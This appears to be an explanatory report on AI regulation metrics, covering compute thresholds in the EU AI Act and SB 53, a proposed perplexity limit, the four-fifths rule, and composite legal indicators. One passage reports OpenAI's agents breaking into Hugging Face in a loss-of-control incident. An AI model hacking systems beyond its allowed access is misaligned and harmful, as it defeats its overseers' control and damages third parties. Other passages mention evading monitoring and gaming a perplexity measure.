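Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each *token* (a word or piece of a word) it reads. A model with 200 billion parameters that reads 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European threshold but about a quarter of the Californian one.

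The other estimate is based on the hardware. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. It would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days and 10²⁶ in about 290.

Both laws count more than the first training run toward their thresholds. The AI Act's recitals include later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. SB 53 includes fine-tuning and *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers or successful actions.

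### Whom the compute thresholds cover

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider must then meet the extra duties in Article 55. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold or of learning that it will. The provider may try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

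A model below 10²⁵ is not presumed safe. The Commission can still designate it after considering its test results, number of users and other criteria. SB 53 has no such procedure, because 10²⁶ is part of its definition of a frontier model.

| | AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Can a developer argue that its model should be exempt? | Yes | No, it can only dispute the count |
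| Can the law cover a model below the threshold? | Yes, if the Commission designates it | No |
| Who can change the number? | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The state legislature |

Defossez and Napier (2026), in *Is the EU AI Act future proof?*, call the European threshold rigid and argue that it encourages regulatory arbitrage, with companies arranging their training to stay below it. The incentive is real, but "rigid" describes SB 53 better than the AI Act, because under the Act a model trained just below 10²⁵ could still be designated.

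SB 53 also has a scope threshold for incidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is probably because SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. On the state's reading, OpenAI had no duty to report the attack under this provision, but that doesn't show whether its safeguards were adequate. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed an earlier, broader bill instead.

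### Leading models below 10²⁶

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) adds that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan credits rapid improvements in algorithms and considers compute an insufficient guide to what a model can do.

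The figure apparently covers all of the training. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a later clarification on social media confirmed that it includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more.

If even one of Anthropic's models was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53 and must publish a safety framework. But the duty to publish a report with each new release covers only models above that threshold, so Anthropic could release a leading model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations without having to publish a report on it. If it published one anyway, a researcher should not count that report as compliance with SB 53. The law would not apply at all to a rival that had never trained a model above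 the threshold, however capable its models were.

The disclosure matters less in Europe, where the threshold is 10²⁵ operations. A model that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations is well above it. Anthropic says that many Claude models used considerably less than 10²⁶, so some may have used fewer than 10²⁵, but the Commission could still designate those.

Outsiders also have trouble telling which models are in scope. Nesov guessed that one generation of Anthropic's Opus models used 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the Californian threshold, but now considers a figure about a quarter of that, which is below it. A researcher relying on such guesses could easily include the wrong models in the denominator of a compliance rate. The rate could also change without any developer behaving better. If six of ten frontier developers comply, the rate is 60%, but if three of the other four never crossed 10²⁶,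 the true rate is six out of seven, or 86%.

A fixed number also becomes less suitable over time. If a new method makes training three times as efficient, a model that once needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations needs only 10²⁶. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would not cover this model, even though the model has the same abilities.

The investor David Sacks has the opposite worry, that a fixed threshold will come to cover too many companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes a post in which he asks whether 10²⁵ operations is still the frontier. He objects that a draft federal bill with that threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford a training run of that size.

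Sacks and Kaplan could both be right, because a fixed threshold can exclude an efficient model from a leading laboratory and include an ordinary one from a start-up. SB 53 limits the burden on start-ups by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Covering efficient models that fall below the threshold would require a change in the law.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and to recommend any changes. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) includes the question of which companies the law should cover among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. California's decision may matter elsewhere too, since the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts New York and Illinois among the states that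 have passed laws on frontier AI.

### Why lawmakers use compute anyway

Compute has a practical advantage over tests of what a model can do because developers can estimate how much they will use before training begins, when they reserve and pay for the chips. Some duties, such as assessing risks during development, need to start before there is a model to test.

Compute is also easy to estimate. A small company can work out in a few minutes that its model's training compute is a thousand times below the threshold, and then disregard it. Large training runs leave bills and computer logs that an inspector can check. When the methods stay the same, more compute tends to produce a more capable model. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

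These are good reasons to use compute to decide which models to examine more closely. They don't show that a model just above the threshold is dangerous or that one just below it is safe. The AI Act uses compute in roughly this way, since a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Kaplan's figures are therefore a stronger argument for adding a power to designate models to SB 53 than for abandoning compute.

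### OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a limit for a different purpose. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. During *pretraining*, the first and usually the longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token. Its *loss*, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, is low if it gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens, and its loss in natural logarithms is about 0.69.

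Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the proposal's central passage. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits, using perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross the first one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would have to define that milestone concretely, for example as a successor to today's practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

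This would be a pass threshold. A company would break its commitment if its model's perplexity fell below the limit too early (lower perplexity means better prediction), whereas a company does nothing wrong by crossing 10²⁶ operations. The limit would be a pledge unless a legislature adopted it as law.

Kaplan welcomes shared measures and has published Anthropic's loss figures, but objects that pretraining loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because reinforcement learning does not affect it. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The tests behind the index used different settings, so small gaps mean little, but the 12-point gap between the two OpenAI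 models is harder to dismiss.

The evaluation organisation METR estimates that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Improvement on measures of capability has not sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why.

Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining alone to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could make models harder to align with human intentions. A company could then stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. This would be worse than a gap in a scope threshold, because the company could use its compliance to present its models as safe.

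Another objection is that developers could easily game the perplexity measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a crude method in which a developer builds a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary English would be infinite, which the limit would permit. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

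Honest companies could still get different results. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one company splits the passage into 150 tokens and the other into 175, their average losses per token are 0.80 and 0.69, and only the second model appears to have reached Pachocki's range. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, and testing every model on the same text, would remove the difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily prepare a shared set of texts.

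| Measure | When a developer knows it | Reflects better pretraining methods? | Reflects reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, before training | No | Yes, but only as extra operations |
| Perplexity | During pretraining | Yes | No |
| Capability tests | After training | Yes | Yes |

According to Radar Digital, Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to developing new systems. Independent evaluators would have access to the laboratories' internal processes. This approach covers more of what matters than a single measure would, but companies would find it harder to agree on when a model had crossed the threshold.

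Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit despite these problems, as long as a reasonable third party judges whether companies comply. Pachocki's post names nobody for this role. Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, and could make a sudden leap once it ended. They still think that slowing progress for a while would be worthwhile, and that developers could improve a flawed first limit later. This is a reasonable argument for starting with perplexity but a weak one for going no further, because a company can avoid the limit by shifting its effort to reinforcement learning.

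### A pass mark for hiring tools

The four-fifths rule dates from 1978, when four federal agencies adopted it in guidelines on how employers select staff. The agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of *adverse impact*, also called disparate impact, which means that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage, even unintentionally.

The guidelines are not a statute, and falling below four-fifths is not in itself illegal. An employer can defend a selection method by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. An employer above four-fifths can still lose a discrimination case. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcement based on disparate impact. The order did not amend the Civil Rights Act, so applicants can still sue over disparate impact.

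According to *Null Compliance*, employers and software developers have strong reasons to aim for a ratio of at least four-fifths, because a lower one attracts scrutiny. Local Law 144 has no pass mark and gives no guidance on how to repair a tool with poor results. It requires employers to publish ratios that the federal agency enforcing job discrimination law would not normally see. When *Null Compliance* appeared in 2024, no federal body had promised to protect employers from liability for what they published.

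The city's rules set a scope threshold for the audits by letting an auditor leave out of the impact ratios any groups that make up less than 2% of the data. An audit can therefore show no ratio below 0.8 partly because the auditor did not calculate ratios for the smallest groups.

The four-fifths rule works badly when there are few applicants. Suppose a tool considers 20 men and 20 women and selects 10 of the men.

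| Women selected | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio | Result under the four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 40% | 0.80 | Passes |
| 7 of 20 | 35% | 0.70 | Fails |

A decision about one woman changes the result. It might depend on a typing error in her application or on which day the employer stopped counting.

A tool can easily fail the four-fifths rule by chance alone when there are few applicants. If it gave every applicant a 50% chance of selection, whatever their sex, it would fail about 46% of the time with 20 applicants of each sex, but only about 3% of the time with 200 of each.

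Large numbers create the opposite problem. If a tool selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.82 and the tool passes, even though chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 900 people. The 1978 guidelines address both problems by allowing agencies to disregard a low ratio based on small numbers and to act on a smaller gap that is statistically and practically significant. A report that gives only "pass" or "fail" omits these qualifications.

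The result also depends on what the auditor counts. A tool that lets through 95% of men and 80% of women has an impact ratio of 0.84, so it passes. But it rejects 20% of women and 5% of men, so women are four times as likely to be rejected. Two tools used in sequence can also fail as a combined process even if each passes on its own. If each has a ratio of 0.85, the combined ratio is 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72.

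An audit summary should give the number of applicants and the selection rates along with the ratio. A ratio of 0.79 is a good reason to investigate if there were 50,000 applicants, but mainly a reason to collect more data if there were only 40.

### How much compliance is enough?

If a regulator knows that 85% of companies meet a duty, it may want to know whether that is enough to say that companies follow the rule. Legal theory has no threshold for this, because its "by and large" condition applies to whole legal systems, and there is no agreed percentage even for them.

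A cut-off of 100% compliance would not be arbitrary, because a duty binds every company in its scope. But hardly any rule would meet it, so it would not help a regulator decide which rules need attention.

There is sometimes a factual reason to set a target below 100%. Measles stops spreading when about 95% of people are immune, so a country has a reason to aim for 95% and not 85%. It's hard to think of an AI duty with a similar tipping point. If one escaped model could cause a disaster, the last developer to secure its models matters as much as the first. Each additional employer that publishes a bias audit probably helps a little, with no jump in benefit at 80% or 90%.

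The number of companies also affects what a compliance threshold requires. If a law binds eight developers and one breaks it, the compliance rate is 87.5%, so a 90% threshold would require all eight to comply. It would also give a missing report from the smallest developer the same weight as one from the largest.

A cut-off makes more sense if it is tied to a decision, such as when to inspect more companies. Suppose an inspection costs €20,000 and always finds any breach, and correcting a breach prevents €100,000 of harm on average. Random inspections are then worthwhile if more than one in five companies is in breach, so the regulator should inspect more when compliance is below 80%.

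In general, the cut-off is 1 − *K* / (*d* × *H*), where *K* is the cost of an inspection, *d* is the chance that it finds an existing breach and *H* is the harm that correcting the breach prevents. With *K* at €20,000 and *d* at 1, three invented duties give very different results:

| Duty | Harm prevented per corrected breach (*H*) | Inspect more if compliance is below |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a summary of training data | €25,000 | 20% |
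| Audit hiring software | €100,000 | 80% |
| Protect a powerful model from theft | €1 million | 98% |

A compliance rate of 85% would be high enough for the first two duties but far too low for the third. The cut-off also depends on inspection quality. If inspectors found only half of the breaches in hiring audits, the cut-off for that duty would fall from 80% to 60%, because each inspection would achieve less. The regulator might do better to train its inspectors first.

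The formula's obvious weakness is that somebody has to estimate the harm. A regulator that wanted to avoid work could choose a low figure, whereas a fixed cut-off of 90% for every rule would be harder to manipulate and easier to explain. A regulator can reduce this problem by publishing its assumptions before it measures compliance, so that it can't adjust them to fit the result. The formula also leaves out deterrence, since companies may behave better when they know inspections are likely. The calculation is hardly necessary for the most dangerous models, because they have so few developers that a regulator can inspect every one.

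The right cut-off depends on the decision. If 40% of small employers break a law because they have never heard of it, sending them a letter may do more than inspecting them. If most employers have found a way to stay outside the law's scope, the city may need to change the law.

The data must also be good enough for the decision. For Local Law 144, the student searches cannot show whether compliance is above or below 80%, because nobody knows how many of the employers searched are subject to the law.

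## Combining indicators into a single score

The AI Act contains dozens of duties, so an official comparing it with another country's law may prefer a single number, called a composite indicator, to a long list of compliance rates. Building one requires choosing which indicators to include, putting them on a common scale, weighting them and picking a way to combine them. Any of these choices can change which law scores higher.

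Ciambra and Casanovas (2014), in *Drafting a composite indicator of validity for regulatory models and legal systems*, suggest treating legal validity itself as a composite, so that a rule is valid only if it is sufficiently just, efficient, effective and enforceable. Kelsen and Hart would disagree, since for them a rule is valid if it passes the legal system's own tests, however wasteful or unpopular it is.

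### A validity test for police data

Ciambra and Casanovas drafted the indicator for CAPER, an EU research project to build a platform for police forces in different countries to share information about organised crime. The platform would combine public material, such as broadcasts and websites, with data from the forces' own files. Because those files are sensitive, every planned measure was to pass a validity test from the start. One model for the test was the privacy impact assessment, in which an organisation looks for risks to people's privacy before launching a project and tries to reduce them.

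Two expressions convey the idea. *V* stands for a rule's validity, *J* for justice, *Ey* for efficiency, *Es* for effectiveness and *Ec* for enforceability:

*V* ≤ *J* + *Ey* + *Es* + *Ec*

(*J* + *Ey* + *Es* + *Ec*) ⟺ *V*

In the first expression, validity is at most the sum of the four parts. The double arrow in the second means "if and only if", so a rule is valid exactly when it has all four qualities. Ciambra and Casanovas warn that the expressions "are not to be understood as formulae" and only convey a first intuition.

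The proposal's explanation in words is clearer. Each part must reach a threshold, and a rule that falls short on any of them is not valid. Suppose a rule lets police forces copy each other's files on the relatives of suspects. The rule might cost little, help catch smugglers and be upheld in court, but it would still be invalid if it scored too low on justice. The proposal does not specify the threshold for justice or any other part.

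The four parts come from an earlier position paper, *A Note on Validity in Law and Regulatory Systems* (Casanovas, 2012), which paired each part with a kind of rule. This pairing helps explain some of the unusual measures chosen two years later.

| Part | Kind of rule | Meaning in 2014 | Planned measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Ethics | Whether people experience the rule as just | Analysis of what people say and write |
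| Efficiency | Policies | The quality of the regulations, services or products that result | A small part of the World Bank's rule-of-law indicators |
| Effectiveness | Soft law, such as non-binding codes and guidelines | Results compared with the resources used | Two frameworks for managing information technology and its security, COBIT and ISO 17799 |
| Enforceability | Hard law, such as statutes | Whether someone could rely on the rule in court | A new measure of how smoothly officials could apply it |

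The definition of effectiveness compares results with their cost, which most people would call efficiency. Later in the paper, Ciambra and Casanovas use both words in the ordinary way: an effective rule reaches its goals, and an efficient one saves time or resources. A platform that caught many smugglers at enormous expense would score badly on effectiveness under the first definition but well under the second.

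The list of parts also changes in the paper's conclusion, where "efficacy" replaces "efficiency", probably by mistake. If the change was deliberate and "efficacy" has Kelsen's meaning, the indicator would depend on whether people follow the rules, which none of the original four parts clearly measures.

Enforceability is the most original of the four. Existing indices mostly record enforcement, meaning what officials did after a rule took effect. Ciambra and Casanovas want officials to be able to find administrative bottlenecks or excessive costs before they adopt a rule. That would be useful, but Ciambra and Casanovas acknowledge that the same bottleneck also lowers effectiveness, so the composite could count one fault twice.

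They consider justice the hardest part to measure. Analysing how people talk about their experience of justice could produce a number, but the number might measure popularity rather than justice. A rule that mistreated a minority could score well if a majority approved of it.

The work was at an "embryonic" stage in 2014. Ciambra and Casanovas had a theory and were beginning to look for data, but they had not put the parts on a common scale or scored any rules.

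### Does the composite measure validity?

If the AI Office had so few staff that Article 53 of the AI Act, which requires providers to summarise their training data, fell below the threshold for enforceability, the article would fail the composite test. But a provider that had published no summary could not use this as a defence in court, because the judges would ask whether the EU had validly adopted the Act, not how well it worked. Even theorists who consider extremely unjust statutes legally invalid do not say the same of inefficient ones.

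The proposal is also partly circular. To score enforceability, an assessor must judge whether a court could base a ruling on the rule, and a court normally does so only if it already accepts the rule as law. The assessor therefore needs to know whether the rule is valid in Hart's sense before calculating whether it is valid in the new sense.

Ciambra and Casanovas reply that they assess empirically how well a regulatory system works and do not describe how judges identify the law. They call validity a *second-order property*, meaning one that depends on other properties, much as the safety of a building depends on its wiring, exits and structure. Casanovas had already contrasted this descriptive approach with the theories of Kelsen, Hart and the Danish jurist Alf Ross. On this view, a legal argument that a rule is valid does not show how the system performs.

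The reply justifies the research but not the name. A police platform can have a sound legal basis and still waste money or harm innocent people, so its designers have good reason to check for both. But Ciambra and Casanovas want professionals to use the indicator when their decisions depend on whether a rule is valid, and a police lawyer could easily take a high score to mean that a data transfer is lawful. In the same paper, they write that the indicator very likely measures "the institutional strengthening of the whole system", and a name based on that phrase would be less misleading.

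Later versions of the proposal apply validity only to a whole regulatory system, not to single rules. This removes the awkward result for Article 53 and brings the proposal a little closer to Kelsen, who made the validity of a whole legal order depend on its efficacy. But the rules of a police platform exist within EU and national law, which would continue if the platform closed, so they are not a legal order of their own.

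### From police data to factories

The theory developed further before anyone produced a score. Araszkiewicz and Casanovas (2016) considered whether legal theory could do without the concept of validity, a possibility they drew from an essay by Ross. They ended with a broad account that gives institutions a central role.

By 2025 the composite had become one part of a larger concept. Casanovas and colleagues call it *ecological validity* and divide it into four kinds:

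- Positive validity concerns the content of the law, which can include constitutional rights and ethical values.
- Empirical validity is the degree of compliance, which must exceed a threshold.
- Composite validity is the statistical result of the composite indicator.
- Formal validity is the logical consistency of the rules.

Treating compliance separately fills a gap in the 2014 proposal. Whoever implements the regulatory model still has to choose the compliance threshold.

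The parts of the composite are still unsettled. The 2025 chapter lists enforceability, efficiency, effectiveness and fairness, with fairness replacing justice. A 2024 position paper by the same four researchers also describes composite validity as an index of "effectivity", effectiveness, fairness and empirical validity. The chapter treats effectivity and empirical validity as the same. If both descriptions hold, compliance would count twice within the composite and a third time as a separate part of ecological validity.

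The tests have moved from police work to manufacturing. OPTIMAI, an EU project, uses sensors and AI to prevent defects in factory products. Casanovas uses the project in *Building a Smart Legal Ecosystem for Industry 5.0* to discuss how the rule of law should apply when people work with robots. In 2024 Casanovas and colleagues wrote that their model "could be tested" in three OPTIMAI pilots, and in 2025 they wrote that it "is being tested" there. One pilot checks product quality with sensors, another gives workers augmented-reality glasses, and the third simulates production on a computer.

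The chapter reports no results from these pilots, and its conclusion lists the metrics for validating the OPTIMAI model as future work. The 2024 paper says of the composite indicator for legal validity, "It does not yet exist." The pilots might show that software can run some legal checks in a working factory, but so far they provide no evidence that a four-part score measures legal validity.

An example from the chapter shows why the metrics are difficult. An employer at a pilot site must not discriminate against workers, directly or indirectly, on grounds such as sex, age or trade union membership. Casanovas and colleagues think programmers can formalise only part of this duty. Software could compare how often men and women get the best shifts, for instance, but someone would still have to judge whether a difference had a lawful explanation.

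Casanovas has since extended the programme to AI in *From AI Risks to Legal and Ethical AI Governance*. The chapter describes its four-dimensional framework as a "first step" towards a fuller model.

### When strengths offset weaknesses

The plus signs in the 2014 expressions cause trouble for anyone who tries to calculate with them. Suppose validity and each of its parts run from 0 to 1. A rule with 0 for justice and 1 for everything else has a sum of 3, so the first expression would allow it to be fully valid, although the proposal says in words that an unjust rule is not valid at all. The second expression makes sense only if the plus signs mean "and". (In Boolean algebra a plus sign usually means "or", so any one of the four qualities would be enough.)

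A sum or an ordinary average lets a high score on one part offset a low score on another. Setting a minimum score for every part prevents this. In the invented example below, rule A is excellent except that hardly anyone could enforce it, while rule B is fairly good throughout.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Efficiency | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Effectiveness | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Enforceability | 0.2 | 0.7 |
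| Arithmetic mean | 0.725 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| At least 0.5 on every part? | No | Yes |

The arithmetic mean, which adds the four scores and divides by four, puts rule A ahead. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the fourth root, puts rule B ahead. Requiring a score of at least 0.5 on every part excludes rule A.

The geometric mean gives a government more reason than the arithmetic mean does to improve its weakest indicator. Raising A's enforceability from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.066 to its geometric mean, while raising its justice score from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.016. Either improvement adds 0.025 to the arithmetic mean, so a government seeking a higher score would choose the cheaper one.

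But the geometric mean works as a threshold only when a part scores zero. If A's enforceability were 0.4, its geometric mean would be 0.73 and A would rank above B, even though 0.4 is below the minimum of 0.5.

Weights matter as much as the formula. With equal weights of 25%, A has the higher arithmetic mean. If enforceability counted for 30% and the other three parts shared the rest equally, A's mean would fall to 0.69, below B's. Few people could confidently justify giving enforceability 25% rather than 30%.

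Joint thresholds suit the 2014 proposal best because it is meant to stop a rule's efficiency from making up for its injustice. But a rule that scores 1 on three parts and 0.49 on the fourth fails, while one that scores 0.5 on all four passes. Measurement errors also accumulate. If a rule should pass all four parts, but each assessment has an independent 10% chance of wrongly failing it, the rule will pass all four only about 66% of the time.

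The right way to combine indicators depends on whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A regulator's telephone line and its online form are partial substitutes, so averaging their quality is reasonable. But clear drafting cannot make up for a court's refusal to apply a rule, so averaging clarity and enforceability could be seriously misleading.

### Putting different measures on one scale

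Scores of 0.9 for justice and 0.9 for efficiency do not necessarily represent equal achievements. To deal with this, Ciambra and Casanovas planned to follow three steps from the OECD's 2008 handbook on composite indicators: define the concept, choose suitable data and *normalise* the data, meaning convert them to a common scale.

Normalising indicators can change a ranking even when nothing has changed in the countries being ranked. A common method gives 0 to the lowest value and 1 to the highest, and places the others proportionally in between. Suppose an index compares two countries on the number of regulators' staff per 100 companies and the share of complaints that officials answer. The lowest staffing value in the group is 0.

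| | Country P | Country Q |
|---|---|---|
| Staff per 100 companies | 10 | 5 |
| Share of complaints answered | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Average if the highest staff figure is 10 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Average if a new country joins with 20 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

P leads at first. When a country with 20 staff per 100 companies joins the comparison, P's staff score falls from 1 to 0.5 and Q's from 0.5 to 0.25, so Q takes the lead. (The complaints figures are already shares, so they stay as they are.)

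Beyond these three steps, the full OECD handbook advises builders to look for indicators that largely repeat each other, since these give one quality extra weight. It also recommends a *sensitivity analysis*, which means recalculating the results with other reasonable weights, scales and formulas. If A scores higher than B under half of the reasonable choices and lower under the rest, reporting a clear winner would be misleading.

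### Scoring national AI policies on paper

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) presents a composite scoring framework designed to compare the AI policies of the European Union and seven countries, including China, India and the United States. It covers everything a government has officially adopted on AI, such as laws, strategies, budgets and guidance, because the best-known law may be a small part of a government's AI policy.

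The framework has 25 criteria in five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, individual rights, and social and economic impact. Each criterion has several sub-criteria. An evaluator gives each sub-criterion a score from 1, if a proper search finds no provision, to 5, if the provision is detailed and complete. Every score must cite the text that supports it. The overall score is

*S* = Σ *w*(category) × Σ *w*(criterion) × Σ *w*(sub-criterion) × score

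With the default weights, the evaluator averages the sub-criteria within each criterion, then the criteria within each category, and finally the five categories, which count for 20% each.

The overall score is an arithmetic mean, so high scores in some categories can offset low scores in others. A country with 5 in four categories and 1 for individual rights would score 4.2, ahead of a country with 4 in every category. A geometric mean would reverse the order, giving the first country 3.6 and the second 4.0. To address this, Prabhakar and colleagues require evaluators to publish the category scores alongside the overall score. Readers can then see the low score for individual rights, but a newspaper that printed only the overall scores would still rank the first country higher.

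The numbers are also less exact than an average makes them look. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that the five levels are in order but need not be equally far apart. The step from no provision to a vague one may matter much less than the step from a partial provision to a clear one, yet each adds one point.

When categories have equal weight, each criterion counts for less in a category that contains more of them. Privacy is one of four criteria in its category and makes up 5% of the total score, while enforceability is one of six and makes up 3.3%.

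The effect is greatest for legal force, which is one of at least four sub-criteria of enforceability and so is worth at most 0.83% of the total. Prabhakar and colleagues give sample scores for legal force, with 5 for the EU and South Korea, which have binding AI statutes, and 2 for Singapore, whose main AI framework is voluntary. If Singapore made its framework binding and its score for legal force rose from 2 to 5, its overall score would rise by only 0.025 points at most, though other scores might also rise if the new law added penalties or rights.

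A score of 5 for legal force also leaves out differences within a law. The AI Act is binding, but many of its duties do not apply yet. Japan's AI Promotion Act is also a statute, but it has no fines for private companies.

When evaluators cannot tell whether a provision exists, perhaps because they lack a reliable translation, they mark the item "not scorable", leave it out of the average, and report how much of the framework they could score. This is fairer than giving missing information a zero, as some company rubrics do, but it can inflate a country's score if the unscored provisions are weak.

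The framework assesses what policies provide on paper. Its second category, "Effectiveness and Feasibility", covers whether a policy names a responsible body and gives it powers, staff and money. A country could score highly in this category even if its regulator inspected nobody and companies ignored the law, so the score measures neither efficacy nor effectiveness. Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge this. They have not yet applied the framework to any country's complete set of policies or checked whether different evaluators would give the same scores.

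### Why the World Bank abandoned Doing Business

Governments may start to manage a score once it becomes important. The World Bank began publishing its Doing Business reports in 2003 and later ranked up to 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. The ranking was based on an equally weighted average of scores on ten topics, including starting a business and paying taxes.

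A single ranking attracted far more attention than ten separate tables would have, and some governments used it to push through reforms. India's government aimed for a place in the top 50, and the country rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years. But India's score was based only on Delhi and Mumbai, so the rise was weak evidence about business elsewhere.

Many countries had similar scores, so a small change could move a country several places. China ranked 78th in the 2018 edition. The Bank later concluded that China should have ranked 85th, because staff had improperly changed data and raised its score by about one point out of 100. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the Bank and reported that senior managers had pressured the staff and had considered including Hong Kong's results in China's. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time, rejected the findings about her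 role. The Bank ended the index in September 2021.

A ranking can also change without improper pressure. Chile fell from 34th to 57th within a few editions, largely because the Bank changed its method. Chileans who saw only the rank could reasonably have concluded that their government had made life harder for business.

The AI framework has some protection against both problems. Prabhakar and colleagues require evaluators to fix the list of documents and the weights before they score anything, so nobody can add a favourable law after seeing a poor result. When the method changes, the old and new scores are not directly comparable. Evaluators also score independently and keep their first scores on record, which would make later changes easier to spot. These rules would not stop a government from passing laws mainly to improve its score, which is fairly easy when a framework rewards detailed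 provisions on paper.

The World Bank's replacement index, Business Ready, first appeared in 2024 and has no overall ranking. It gives separate scores for regulations, for the public services that support them and for how easily firms can deal with both in practice. A similar AI index would score a country's rules, its enforcement and its companies' compliance separately. It would get less press coverage, but readers could see when a country had excellent rules and no inspectors, which an average score can obscure.

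## Designing and checking a compliance indicator

An indicator for a single duty is easier to build than a score for a whole law, because nobody has to weigh privacy against enforceability. A good example is the duty to publish a summary of training content in Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act. It applies whenever a provider puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, and it should result in a public document. The indicator should estimate the share of models whose providers meet this duty.

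### What the duty requires

The Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary", and compliance would be nearly impossible to score from that phrase alone. But providers must also follow an official template, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explains what belongs in it.

The template starts with the provider, the model and the rough amount of each kind of data. Providers must then name every public dataset that supplies more than 3% of the public data of its kind. Those that collect web pages themselves must name their *crawlers*, the programs that fetch the pages, and list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The last part covers what the provider did about copyright holders who had opted out and about illegal content.

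Other parts of the template require much less detail. There are only three size ranges for text, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises such broad ranges as too ambiguous. A provider that has licensed data from rights holders need only say so and tick whether the data are text, images or something else. A novelist could therefore read a fully compliant summary and still not know whether a particular book was in the data. This makes the duty less effective, since its aim is to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, but it shouldn't count against the provider in a compliance indicator.

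### Listing the models in scope

The next step is to list the models that need a summary. *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a Commission announcement published by PubAffairs Bruxelles, describes general-purpose models as those trained with more than 10²³ operations and able to generate language. That number comes from non-binding guidelines, and the Act's own definition has no compute threshold.

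Some developers have confused the two. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched more than four million project pages on Hugging Face and found 1,394 with a relevant mention of the Act. On one page, the owner claimed that the model was exempt because the Act sets a threshold of 10²³. Most projects on the platform are probably not general-purpose models, so the rarity of relevant mentions is not evidence of widespread breach.

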